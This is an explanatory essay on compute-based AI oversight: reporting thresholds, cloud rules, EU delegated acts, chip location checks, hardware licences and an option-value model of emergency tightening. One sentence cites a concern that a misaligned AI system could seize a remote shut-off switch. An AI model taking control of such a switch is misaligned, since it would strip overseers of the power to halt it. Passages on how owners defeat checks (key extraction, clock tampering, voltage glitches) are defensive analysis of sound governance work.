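# Light compute monitoring that can be tightened in an emergency: insurance or slippery slope?

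## What light compute monitoring is and why it divides people

Light compute monitoring is a form of AI oversight in which a government records who is using very large amounts of computing power, where, and how much. It does not look at the data, the code or the finished model. Some supporters want officials to be able to tighten the monitoring quickly if a serious danger appeared, so that the system works as insurance. Civil-liberties critics object to that feature because officials could also use it when there is no emergency.

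### Compute, and why it is hard to hide

Compute is the processing power used to train or run an AI model. Its usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one arithmetic step, typically adding or multiplying two numbers.

Most of the arithmetic in building a model happens in training. A model consists largely of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training corrects little by little as the model processes huge amounts of text or other data. The number of operations rises with the number of weights, the amount of data and the number of passes over it. Developers use this much compute because general performance improves predictably with more of it, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The largest training runs have doubled in size roughly every six months, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level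 Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

The most important threshold in American policy is 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip when the threshold appeared, performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second, and Sastry and colleagues assume that a training run achieves 30 per cent of that peak. A run of 10^26 operations would then need about 94 million chip-hours, or 40,000 chips running continuously for a little over three months. At their assumed rental price of $5.60 per chip-hour, this would cost about $520 million, though their own cautious estimate is "no less than $100 million". No private person, university laboratory or small start-up spends that much.

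A project of this size leaves traces. It needs a building with its own power supply and cooling, and Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres were in the 100-megawatt class in 2023. It also needs chips from very few suppliers. Around 2020 to 2023, TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML produced. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, and a few firms dominated cloud computing, the renting out of computers over a network. Unlike data and algorithms, which anyone with a copy can pass on at almost no cost, a chip can be in only one place, and its owner can refuse to let others use it.

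The same concentration lets a monitor ignore nearly everyone. Data-centre AI chips were roughly one in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022, so a system confined to them would not need to cover phones, laptops or games consoles. That separation may not last. Sastry and colleagues note that better methods for splitting a training run across sites, or for linking consumer chips together, would weaken it, and that developers need fewer operations every year to train a model to any given level of ability.

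### Usage facts and content

Companies already keep much of the data a light system would collect. Heim, Fist and colleagues reviewed the privacy policies of large and small cloud providers and interviewed six of those providers for *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). The table summarizes their findings.

| Kind of information | Examples | Does the cloud provider already have it? |
|---|---|---|
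| Customer | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses, times of access | Yes, though customers can fake much of it |
| Billing | Type of hardware, hours of use | Yes, and customers can hardly alter it |
| Cluster (a group of linked machines) | Power draw, network traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance |
| Single machine | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do |
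| Workload | Code, data, training settings | No; providers typically cannot inspect it |

Every row except the last describes usage, meaning the customer, time, quantity or place. The last row is content, as are the model's weights, because anyone who copies the weights has the model.

Other companies hold less detailed records. A data-centre operator meters electricity for the whole site, which shows a large load but not its purpose. Ansari points out that a climate simulation can look much like a training run, and found no published study of how often power data alone would raise a false alarm. A chip maker's sales records show its direct buyers but not where the chips end up. Chips also contain counters, built for debugging, that track operations, memory accesses and power. Firmware (the low-level software in a device) can access these counters, so they would be poor evidence against an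 owner determined to cheat. When an AI developer runs its own data centre, it is both provider and customer, so no outside party has an independent billing record.

The line between usage and content is also less firm than the table suggests, because usage data can support guesses about content. Researchers trained software to identify which of ten AI model designs a workload used from machine-level signals, and it was right 95 per cent of the time. Heim and colleagues doubt it would be as accurate in a commercial data centre, because the researchers generated most of the test workloads themselves, on a small range of hardware. Even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Heim and colleagues also concede that collecting some kinds of machine-level metadata could expose details of a customer's data. A system that collects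 only usage data can therefore become more revealing by sampling more finely.

### The American attempt of 2023 and 2024

The United States came close to running a light system of this kind. In section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to require two kinds of report (Federal Register, 2023).

The first sort of report came from developers of powerful general-purpose models with potentially dangerous uses. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. (The European Union chose 10^25 for its own rules.) Developers had to report their training plans, who owned and possessed the weights, how they protected training and weights against theft, and the results of red-team tests, which try to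 elicit dangerous behaviour from a model. The second sort of report came from anyone with a very large computing cluster, and covered its existence, location and total computing power. A cluster counted if it sat in a single data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits a second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second, which takes about 100,000 H100 chips. At that speed, a cluster would complete a 10^26 run in under twelve days.

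These demands were light in that they covered few firms. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, had taken an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations to train, a fifth of the general threshold. The requirements for firms above the threshold were less light, because security measures and test results go well beyond who, where and how much, but nobody had to hand over code, data or weights.

The order also called for a rule on foreign customers of American cloud companies. The draft appeared on 29 January 2024 as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024); the bureau is the arm of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. Under the text preserved in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (KYC stands for "know your customer"), a provider had to verify the identity of every foreign customer. Once it knew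 that such a customer was training a large model of concern, it had 15 days to report:

- the customer's name, address, contact details, means of payment and IP addresses
- the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates and the type of chip
- the customer's arrangements for protecting the weights, and any serious security breach in the previous four years

Customers with no foreign owners fell outside the scheme.

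Most of this list consists of usage facts. The problem was what would trigger the duty to report. Lu (2025) observes in *Compute Monitoring*, a law-review study of the civil-liberties questions, that the draft tied this duty to what a model might be able to do and left it unclear who would judge that and how. A provider that took the duty seriously might have had to look into its customers' data. The draft did allow Commerce to clarify when the duty applied by publishing technical conditions, and a plain compute threshold would have removed most of the worry, but customers would have had to trust the department to choose one.

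President Trump rescinded the 2023 order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The cloud rule never got past the draft stage. The digital regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert, in its entry *Executive Order for Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS) Providers*, still lists officials as processing the comments they had received by 29 April 2024. Ansari argues that the episode shows reporting through cloud companies is workable, but this seems too generous because no cloud company ever had to obey the rule.

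### The dilemma

Suppose a system like the one from 2023 is in force, and officials receive credible evidence that a model now in training could help its users make a biological weapon. They can use the register to find out which company is responsible, where its cluster is and roughly how big the run is. But they can't use it to find out what data the model is being trained on, and it gives them no means of stopping the run. If nobody can add to the system, it provides little insurance, because the government must build everything else it needs during the crisis.

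Light monitoring would work as insurance if the agency could tighten it in an emergency. Officials could demand daily reports, then machine-level data, then a halt, each by an order that takes effect within hours. But the same orders could be used when there is no emergency, against a company that has annoyed the government, or by a later administration with aims that nobody mentioned when the system was set up. The orders are fast because they skip slow steps, such as a vote in the legislature, a court hearing or the installation of new equipment, and those steps also make abuse harder.

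The draft cloud rule had both problems to some degree. Even without an emergency, officials could respond to any report by requesting more information about activities that raised national-security concerns, and the provider had 15 days to reply. Commerce could also restrict or forbid foreign accounts linked to malicious cyber activity, but providers did not have to act until 180 days after the decision. That delay gave customers time to object, but it was about twice as long as the three-month training run calculated above, so the power would have been of no use against such a run already under way.

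*Tightening* is any change that lets a monitoring system collect more information, cover more, report more often or stop a computation. *Expansion* is tightening, or use for a new purpose, without the emergency that was meant to justify it. An engineer could not distinguish the two by inspecting the system, because they differ in the reason for the change and in who had to agree to it.

Monitoring can expand without bad faith. In 2024, Heim and colleagues openly proposed, as ordinary regulation, that providers should also record and validate domestic customers at the frontier, verify what large customers were doing, and in some cases cut them off. If a government adopted those measures in calm times, a system presented to the public as a light register with an emergency setting would still have expanded a long way. Coverage can also grow without anyone deciding to expand it. Sastry and colleagues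 describe a sceptic's worry that a threshold that is high today will cover a sizable part of the industry as compute use rises.

A *cap* is a limit on how far anyone can tighten the system. It can be set by the hardware, by cryptographic keys divided among several parties, or by law. A hard cap cannot be removed from systems already in use. For example, a chip has a hard cap if it has no circuit for reporting on its workload. A liftable cap can be removed through a stated procedure, such as a vote or a set of signatures. Any cap that stops an abusive official from tightening the system also restricts, to some degree, an honest official in a real emergency, so the practical question is how much insurance we give up for a given amount of protection against abuse.

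### Who stands where

The people who developed the case for compute governance also warn about it. "Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence", a paper by Sastry and colleagues, calls compute governance a "double-edged sword" that governments could use to "infringe on civil liberties, prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes". Its nineteen contributors include staff of OpenAI and of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and they do not agree on which of the measures it describes would be desirable, if any. The paper says that remote shut-off, the most forceful kind of tightening, may be warranted only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high, partly because hackers or a misaligned AI system could take control of the switch. It recommends leaving small-scale computing alone, developing techniques that reveal only whether a user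 has complied, and applying procedural safeguards to every control.

Objections from outside that group are broader. Sastry and colleagues name Adam Thierer and Jeremy Howard as critics who worry about privacy and consider any central authority over a resource the whole economy needs dangerous. Thierer also argues that computing has driven growth largely because nobody needed permission to use it. Lu takes a middle position, arguing that the American constitution probably allows mandatory reports of objective quantities, such as processing power or the length of a training run, but probably does not allow the government to force providers to open encrypted customer data.

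The current American government is concerned instead about competition with China. Its June 2026 order asks developers to voluntarily share certain advanced models with the government up to 30 days before release. According to a law firm's summary, Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), an earlier draft reportedly specified 90 days and was withdrawn after the president reportedly worried that it would hold American companies back.

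## How a light system is tightened, step by step

An official who wants to tighten a monitoring system can change five things: how large a computation must be before it is monitored, which firms have to report, what they report, how often they report it, and what the agency may do with the information. Some of these changes need only a signature, while others require a new generation of chips. They also differ in how soon the public would notice.

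### Five things an official can change

The size threshold is a number in a legal text, so whoever may amend the text can change it without any change to equipment. An agency may need only days or months to do this, while a legislature usually needs longer. Developers near the threshold notice at once, because the new figure must be public before anyone can obey it. A small edit can extend the rules to much smaller developers. On the assumptions that gave a 10^26 run a price of about $520 million, a run of 10^24 operations costs about $5 million, which a start-up or a well-funded university laboratory could pay.

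Which firms have to report depends on whether the rules cover foreign customers or all customers, and whether they cover only cloud companies or also developers with their own data centres. Agencies change these definitions by regulation, in public but at very different speeds. The American draft rule on cloud customers has been unfinished since January 2024. On 16 November 2026 the bureau that drafted it announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips, which took effect three days later. An overseas data centre now needs an American licence if it supplies more than 12 million points of processing performance to firms with headquarters in China, according to Faisal (2026) in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. That limit is about 760 H100 chips on the usual export-control formula. Data centres already above it have until 17 February 2027. Congress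 exempted export-control rules from the ordinary duty to publish a draft and invite comments, which helps explain the pace. How fast an agency can regulate therefore depends a good deal on the powers the legislature gave it beforehand.

How hard it is to collect new information depends on where that information is. Billing records already exist, so an order to hand them over is enough. Information about what a chip is computing exists only inside the machine, and someone must build a way to get it out. In *Part II* of a study for ARIA, a British government research agency, Petrie and Aarne (2025) compare four ways to do this. Changing software or firmware is fastest, but both rely on the limited security of existing devices. Engineers could also retrofit a separate component or build one into the chip, and building it in is the slowest option. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to change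 the leading chip designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful at the frontier, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. A new chip generation is hard to introduce quietly, but a firmware update could start collecting new data without outsiders knowing, unless they can inspect the code.

Reporting frequency is the least noticeable of the five. An agency that receives quarterly reports may be able to demand daily ones in a letter to a single firm, and changing the interval on a device only means changing a stored number. But more frequent sampling makes usage data more revealing.

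The power to act has three levels. An agency can observe, require a licence before certain work begins, or block work, either by ordering the owner to stop or through the device itself. Moving up a level normally takes a statute, with months or years of public argument, though the rule of November 2026 was quick because Congress had granted the licensing power long before. Blocking through the device also requires hardware built to allow it. Once owners have installed such hardware, whoever holds the signing keys has the technical means to block work, whether or not a legislature has approved it.

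### Changing a number: the European threshold

The European Union designed its threshold to be adjustable. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes once training has used more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must then test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack. A single amendment lowering the threshold would therefore extend these duties to more firms and produce new information about them.

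The Commission can change the number by delegated act. This is a law the Commission writes under authority granted by the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit. The Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the act and sends it to both bodies. Either can veto it within three months and can extend that period by another three. If both say early that they have no objection, the act can take effect sooner. The Commission's authority runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either can also revoke it at any time.

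This process is public and slow, so it suits gradual adjustment much better than an emergency. A run of 10^26 operations on 40,000 H100 chips would be nearly over after the three-month wait alone, and drafting and consultation come before that. The Commission may raise or lower the threshold to keep up with the state of the art, for instance because better algorithms achieve more with fewer operations, but an accident or a threat alone is not a reason to change it.

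The Commission can act more quickly on a single worrying model by designating it as posing systemic risk, even if the model is below the threshold. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, weighing criteria such as the model's size, training data and number of users. Parliament and the Council cannot veto a designation, and the provider must wait six months before asking for a reassessment. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model, and call on the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and it can fine providers that refuse. These powers concern a model's place on the European market and give the Commission no technical means of stopping a computation.

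### Changing what a chip reports: location checks

A location check works because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back. If the round trip takes *t* seconds, the chip is at most *ct*/2 from the landmark, where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. A reply within ten milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds the speed of light, so the realistic limit is nearer 1,000 kilometres.

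Suppose a company in Johor, Malaysia, buys a chip, and the landmark is in Singapore. Shenzhen in China is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds at the speed of light and about 26 through fibre. A signed reply after three milliseconds shows that the chip is not in Shenzhen. A reply after 40 milliseconds shows very little, because the chip could be in Shenzhen or in Johor behind a congested network. An owner can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than the distance allows, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby, while a slow one gives an investigator only a lead.

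Replies to several landmarks narrow the area further. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, that the best accuracy is about 20 miles. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, though not always Johor from Singapore. Because the method locates the key rather than the chip, a smuggler who extracted the key could leave it in a small device near the landmark and ship the chip elsewhere. The check therefore depends on how well the chip is protected against tampering.

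CSET studied these checks as a way to enforce American export controls. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, and interviews Jacob Feldgoise, one of the CSET researchers. His team compared physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation by satellite, network or signal delay. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal-delay checks, which CSET calls ping-based, met all four criteria. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal-delay checks did.

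Nobody knows how many chips smugglers divert, so the cost figures from any one scenario deserve little trust. The ranking is more reliable because it held in every scenario the team tried. Feldgoise still says pings have serious limitations and recommends physical inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up suspicious results.

Ping checks, the most cost-effective way to detect smuggling, are also easier to turn into a means of control than inspections, which cannot stop a chip from working. A ping check becomes a restriction if the firmware gains a rule that shuts down any chip that has not recently proved it is near an approved landmark. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) lists this restriction among the possible uses of the chip design it proposes. The key, the landmarks and the measurement would stay the same, and if the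 chip's firmware can refuse work, the manufacturer would need to sign only one update.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some kind of check on exported AI chips. The original version, the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), presented this partly as a bargain in which better detection of smuggling would allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to partner countries.

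A later and much longer version is Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which a Michigan congressman drafted in June as an addition to the annual defence bill. It defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough for the Secretary of Commerce to choose among:

- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site
- periodic statements by a reliable company, normally an American one, that all the chips under its control are accounted for
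- ping-based checks through a trusted landmark server
- any other method that the Secretary finds can show with significant confidence that a chip has not gone to a prohibited destination

The Secretary would have 210 days after enactment to tell Congress which mechanisms the department planned to propose, 270 days to publish draft regulations, and one year to issue the final rule and impose the requirement. This first round could use only techniques already feasible on the day the law took effect.

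Further rounds could go beyond that. Within two years, and then annually for three more, the Secretary would have to study whether to improve the mechanisms. The study must cover protection against tampering and any other method the Secretary considers appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of the chips, which is much broader than smuggling. The Secretary could then require the improved mechanisms on newly exported chips within two years of finishing a study. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, calculates that improvements might arrive as late as four years after the law. Rehman wants faster action and points out that the 2025 bill allowed only 180 days for the first requirement and one year for the first study. The 2025 bill also used "shall" for the Secretary's power to require the improvements,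 where later versions use "may".

Other provisions in Huizenga's text would let the department tighten the system without returning to Congress. The Secretary could add countries to the list of prohibited destinations, and could keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. Loosening the system would take more notice than tightening it. The Secretary must give Congress 30 days' warning and a detailed quantitative justification before waiving a requirement. Adding a mechanism requires consulting the public and reporting to Congress, but the text sets no waiting period between the report and the new requirement.

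The text also states that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a kill switch, geofencing (a restriction on where a chip will work) or location checks that need physical changes to hardware, or to apply the requirements to chips inside the United States. On a plain reading, this does not forbid any of these measures. A future Secretary might argue that geofencing exported chips is an "enhanced" mechanism, and a court would have to decide.

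The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that a move was under way by July to put it and two other export-control measures into the defence bill. Politico reported on 3 December that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had signalled his support, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that his was the last approval the measures needed before they could go into the defence bill, and that the full text could appear within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so some version of the Act will probably take effect, though its wording may differ from Huizenga's.

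### How Nvidia tightened its own system

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had privately assured him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

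Nvidia's later conduct supports his account. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their own chips across data centres. *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware) relayed a report that cloud providers there had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. Then, on 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require Fleet Intelligence for all neoclouds (newer cloud companies that buy AI chips and rent out their computing power) outside the United States (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). These overseas companies must use the tool to prove where their chips are (Stanciuc, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, 2026). The tool covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location from server data and signal delay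 (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Nvidia gave no starting date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News.

In under a year, a voluntary management tool became a condition of doing business, without a statute or new chips. Nvidia made this change through its commercial terms, which its customers can hardly refuse while demand for its chips exceeds supply. Nvidia announced the change, but a supplier does not have to. Faisal cites a report that Nvidia now also requires neoclouds to disclose who their customers are and how much computing capacity each one needs before it allocates any chips. Nvidia has not published that requirement. A government seeking the same information through regulation would have had to issue a public rule.

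### Changing what a chip allows: flexHEG

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) would go much further than a location check. Petrie and colleagues proposed the design in April 2025 with several technical problems still to solve, and they expected early versions to compromise on security and on the complexity of the rules.

The device has a tamper-proof enclosure around the AI chip, its memory and a smaller "guarantee processor". The guarantee processor sits between the chip and the outside world, where it can read all the data and instructions that pass in either direction. It can also sign statements about them, so that an outsider could learn that a model's training took fewer than a given number of operations without learning the exact number or anything about the model's design. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a circuit erases the secret keys, and it can also destroy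 the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

The guarantee processor can just report, or its firmware can enforce a ruleset. A ruleset might require certain safety features in any training run above a set size, or block such runs altogether. To change the ruleset, the authorized parties write new firmware and sign it with their keys, and the device installs the update only if the signatures are valid. The authorized party could be the owner alone or a group of states, a set number of which would have to sign (k-of-n approval). Petrie and Aarne also describe rollback protection, which makes a device reject firmware with an older version number and would stop an owner from going back to a looser ruleset. The designers can restrict what later updates may do.

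A signed update has no effect if the owner never installs it. Petrie and colleagues therefore propose that permission to operate should expire. A device would have to install an update at regular intervals, every three months in their example, or the guarantee processor would block the chip. The interval is programmable, so the authorized parties could shorten it when they want tighter control.

An operating licence works the same way. It is a signed permission that expires, and a chip without a valid licence blocks some or all work. The licence could apply only to computations above a certain size, and the issuer could renew it only after receiving evidence that the owner had followed the rules.

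### Why a lapse works better than a stop signal

Suppose an agency wants to halt a training run and the owner of the chips wants to continue. If the chips are built to stop when they receive a signal, the owner can keep them running by unplugging the outside network connection, filtering the traffic or pretending that the message never arrived. Chips with an expiring licence stop unless the licence is renewed. Renewal requires a fresh signature that only the issuer can make, so an owner who cuts the connection only prevents the renewal needed to keep the chips running.

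The owner can still attack the system in two ways. The first is to tamper with the chip's clock so that it accepts an expired licence, which is why Petrie and Aarne include accurate timekeeping among their design goals. The second is to bypass the signature check. On some existing chips, an attacker with physical access can disturb the supply voltage just as the device checks its firmware, making it run unauthorized firmware. A licence on an ordinary chip would stop a law-abiding company, and perhaps a careless cheat, but not a well-equipped state. Petrie and Aarne still think it may be possible to add simple licences to existing chips through firmware, with the chip designer's help.

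Licence expiry is reliable but slow, because a chip keeps working until its licence runs out. If chips renew every 90 days on dates spread evenly over that period, an agency that stops signing renewals today will have stopped a tenth of them after nine days and half after 45. An owner who expects this could renew every chip the day before and have 90 days of work left, enough for all but roughly the last week of the 10^26 run on 40,000 H100 chips.

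Officials also could not avoid this delay by shortening the interval during an emergency. The new interval would arrive in an update, which an unwilling owner could put off installing until the old interval ran out. A cut from three months to one week could therefore take three months to bind the owners it was aimed at, although cooperative owners might comply the same day. To stop an unwilling owner within a week, a government would have to require weekly renewals before the emergency began. These renewals need not reveal any more about the owner's work, but every owner would depend on the issuer every week.

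That dependence is risky even if the issuer is honest. A failed server, a lost key or a government shutdown could halt lawful work across an industry, unless devices always allow a baseline set of uses. A refusal to renew is also easier to conceal than an order to stop. An order has a date, an author and usually a stated reason that the owner can challenge in court, whereas a licence can lapse because an official did not answer a request.

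### From light to strict

The table lists the steps roughly from lightest to strictest. "Signature" means a lawmaker, official, supplier or key holder can approve the change without anyone replacing equipment.

| Step | Act that brings it about | What mostly sets the pace | New hardware or only a signature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register who runs very large computations, where, and how much compute they use | Statute or regulation | Legal procedure | Signature |
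| Lower the size threshold | Amended regulation; delegated act in the EU | Days under American export-control law; three to six months of possible veto in the EU, after drafting | Signature |
| Cover more firms, such as domestic customers | Regulation or a supplier's terms | Legal procedure, or the supplier's bargaining power | Signature |
| Demand reports more often | Order, guidance or device setting | How fast firms can produce the reports | Signature |
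| Check where chips are | Regulation or a supplier's terms, plus software | One year under Huizenga's text | Signature, if the chips already hold a protected key |
| Collect facts about the workload | Regulation, plus software or firmware | Writing the code; 3.7 to 7.9 years for built-in hardware | Signature for weak evidence; new hardware for evidence that resists a determined cheat |
| Make chips work only in approved places | Firmware update | Getting owners to install it | Signature, if the firmware can refuse work; otherwise new hardware |
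| Require an operating licence for large runs | Legal authority, plus firmware update | Getting owners to install it | Signature for a weak version; new hardware for one that resists physical attack |
| Shorten the licence or update interval | Firmware update | Up to one full interval at the old length | Signature, once the device exists |
| Stop the chips | Refusal to renew | The time left on the current licence | Neither: the issuer simply does not sign |

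## What the option to tighten is worth

A government that builds a light monitoring system that it can tighten pays now for the ability to act later. Economists call the value of that ability *option value*, and they have known how to calculate it in simple cases since the 1970s.

### Option value and ordinary insurance

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained the value of delaying an irreversible decision in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Someone who clears a wild valley for development cannot restore it, but waiting leaves the option to clear it later. If better information about the valley's worth will arrive in the meantime, waiting has a value that a plain comparison of expected benefits leaves out. Claude Henry reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974), showing that planners who replace every uncertain quantity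 with its average will choose the irreversible course too often.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck give a worked example in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm can spend $1,600 on a factory that makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will move to $300 or $100, with equal chances, and stay there. At 10 per cent interest, the expected income from building now is worth $2,200 today, which leaves a profit of $600. If the firm waits a year, it will build only if the price has risen. The factory's lifetime profit would then be worth $1,700 next year, or $1,545 today. Since the chance of a rise is one in two, waiting is worth $773, which is $173 more than building now.

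AI chips raise the same problem. A chip that leaves the factory without a protected key or a way to check licences will usually stay that way, so a government that builds no monitoring system now can't switch to one in a crisis. But a monitoring system can also be hard to remove, if the agency running it has staff, money and legal powers and resists abolition. A critic can therefore use Arrow and Fisher's argument to support waiting until we know more about the danger before creating such an agency.

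The option also differs from ordinary insurance. After a fire, an insurer pays the homeowner, who only has to show that the fire happened and what it destroyed. An option to tighten gives officials a chance to prevent a loss rather than compensation for one, and they must decide to use it beforehand, while experts still disagree about the danger. Officials may also be able to tighten monitoring whenever they like, whereas a homeowner can't collect on a fire policy unless there has been a fire.

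Many people in the industry want an option like this. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", and that the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The statement does not specify a design, and one signatory added that a bad implementation could make things worse.

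### A formula for the value

The considerations for and against the system fit into one line:

*V = p(s₁ − s₀)L − C − qH*

- *V* is the net value of having the system, over a fixed period such as ten years.
- *p* is the chance of an emergency that tightening could help with.
- *s₁* is the chance that tightening works in time if the system already exists.
- *s₀* is the same chance if the government has to start from nothing.
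- *L* is the loss averted when tightening works, minus what the halt itself costs.
- *C* is the cost of running the system.
- *q* is the added chance of expansion (tightening or new uses without an emergency).
- *H* is the harm that expansion does.

A halt that officials order in good faith on mistaken evidence belongs under *q* and *H*, because there was no emergency.

Nobody has measured these quantities, so the following numbers are only illustrative. Let *p* be 10 per cent, *s₁* 40 per cent, *s₀* 10 per cent and *q* 10 per cent, and let *L* be 1,000, *C* 2 and *H* 100, in, say, billions of dollars. The expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 30. Subtracting the running cost of 2 and the expected harm from expansion of 0.1 × 100 = 10 gives a *V* of 18. The table shows how far each term can change, with the others held fixed, before *V* reaches zero.

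| Term | Base example | Value at which *V* is zero |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, chance of a relevant emergency | 10% | 4% |
| *s₁*, chance of success with the system | 40% | 22% |
| *s₀*, chance of success without it | 10% | 28% |
| *L*, loss averted | 1,000 | 400 |
| *C*, running cost | 2 | 20 |
| *q*, added chance of expansion | 10% | 28% |
| *H*, harm from expansion | 100 | 280 |

Much of the disagreement between supporters and critics is about the ratio of *L* to *H*. Someone who thinks advanced AI could kill millions of people can set *L* so high that almost any system looks worthwhile, and a critic who fears permanent authoritarian rule can set *H* just as high. If *H* were also 1,000, *V* would be −72, and the system would be worth having only if *q* were below 2.8 per cent. The two sides could agree about the danger from AI and still reach opposite conclusions because they trust governments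 to different degrees. The terms also affect each other. For example, a cap on tightening reduces *q* but usually reduces *s₁* too.

### How long the means take to build

The gap between *s₁* and *s₀* depends on how much of the work a government can leave until the emergency begins. It can demand billing records within days, but Petrie and Aarne estimate that new hardware takes 3.7 to 7.9 years. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), from the same research project, cites reports that a major change to Nvidia's chip architecture takes three years from design to rollout. Nvidia does not publish its timelines, so this figure is second-hand.

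O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that, because of these delays, technical research "cannot be purely reactive". They want researchers to build a set of tools now so that governments and developers can later decide whether to use them. They also warn that manufacturers are producing more and more chips without hardware-enabled mechanisms, and that these chips are harder to govern.

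The later a new mechanism goes into chips, the more computing power will lack it. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every year, old chips stay in use, and the mechanism goes into every chip made three or more years from now. By then, the chips without it will have eight times the computing power of today's entire stock. Chips with it will supply half of all computing power after one more year and three-quarters after two, but the old chips will still be in use. Starting a year earlier would halve the old chips' computing power. If the 450,000 chips that smugglers are thought to have taken into China were all as fast as an H100, they could supply eleven runs of 10^26 operations at once, with 40,000 chips for each.

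Engineers could shorten the wait by retrofitting existing chips with a separate component. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that this would also reduce dependence on chip designers, but that an attacker might find the component easier to disconnect. How much this matters depends on the opponent. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish owners who spend little on cheating and fear discovery, those who spend a lot but still want to avoid being caught, and those who spend a lot and do not care who finds out. A retrofit could raise *s₁* considerably against a company that fears prosecution, but would raise it much less against a hostile state.

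The chance of success without the system is not zero either. Petrie and colleagues list measures that governments could introduce more quickly than FlexHEG devices, including inspections, rewards for whistleblowers, and financial and other intelligence work. They advise keeping these measures available in case the hardware comes too late, and concede that the hardware may be unnecessary between states that trust each other enough. The case for special hardware is weaker still within one country. A government that knows where a data centre is can go to court or send inspectors, which requires a register but no new chip. If these ordinary means gave it a 28 per cent chance of success, the system in the base example would be worth nothing.

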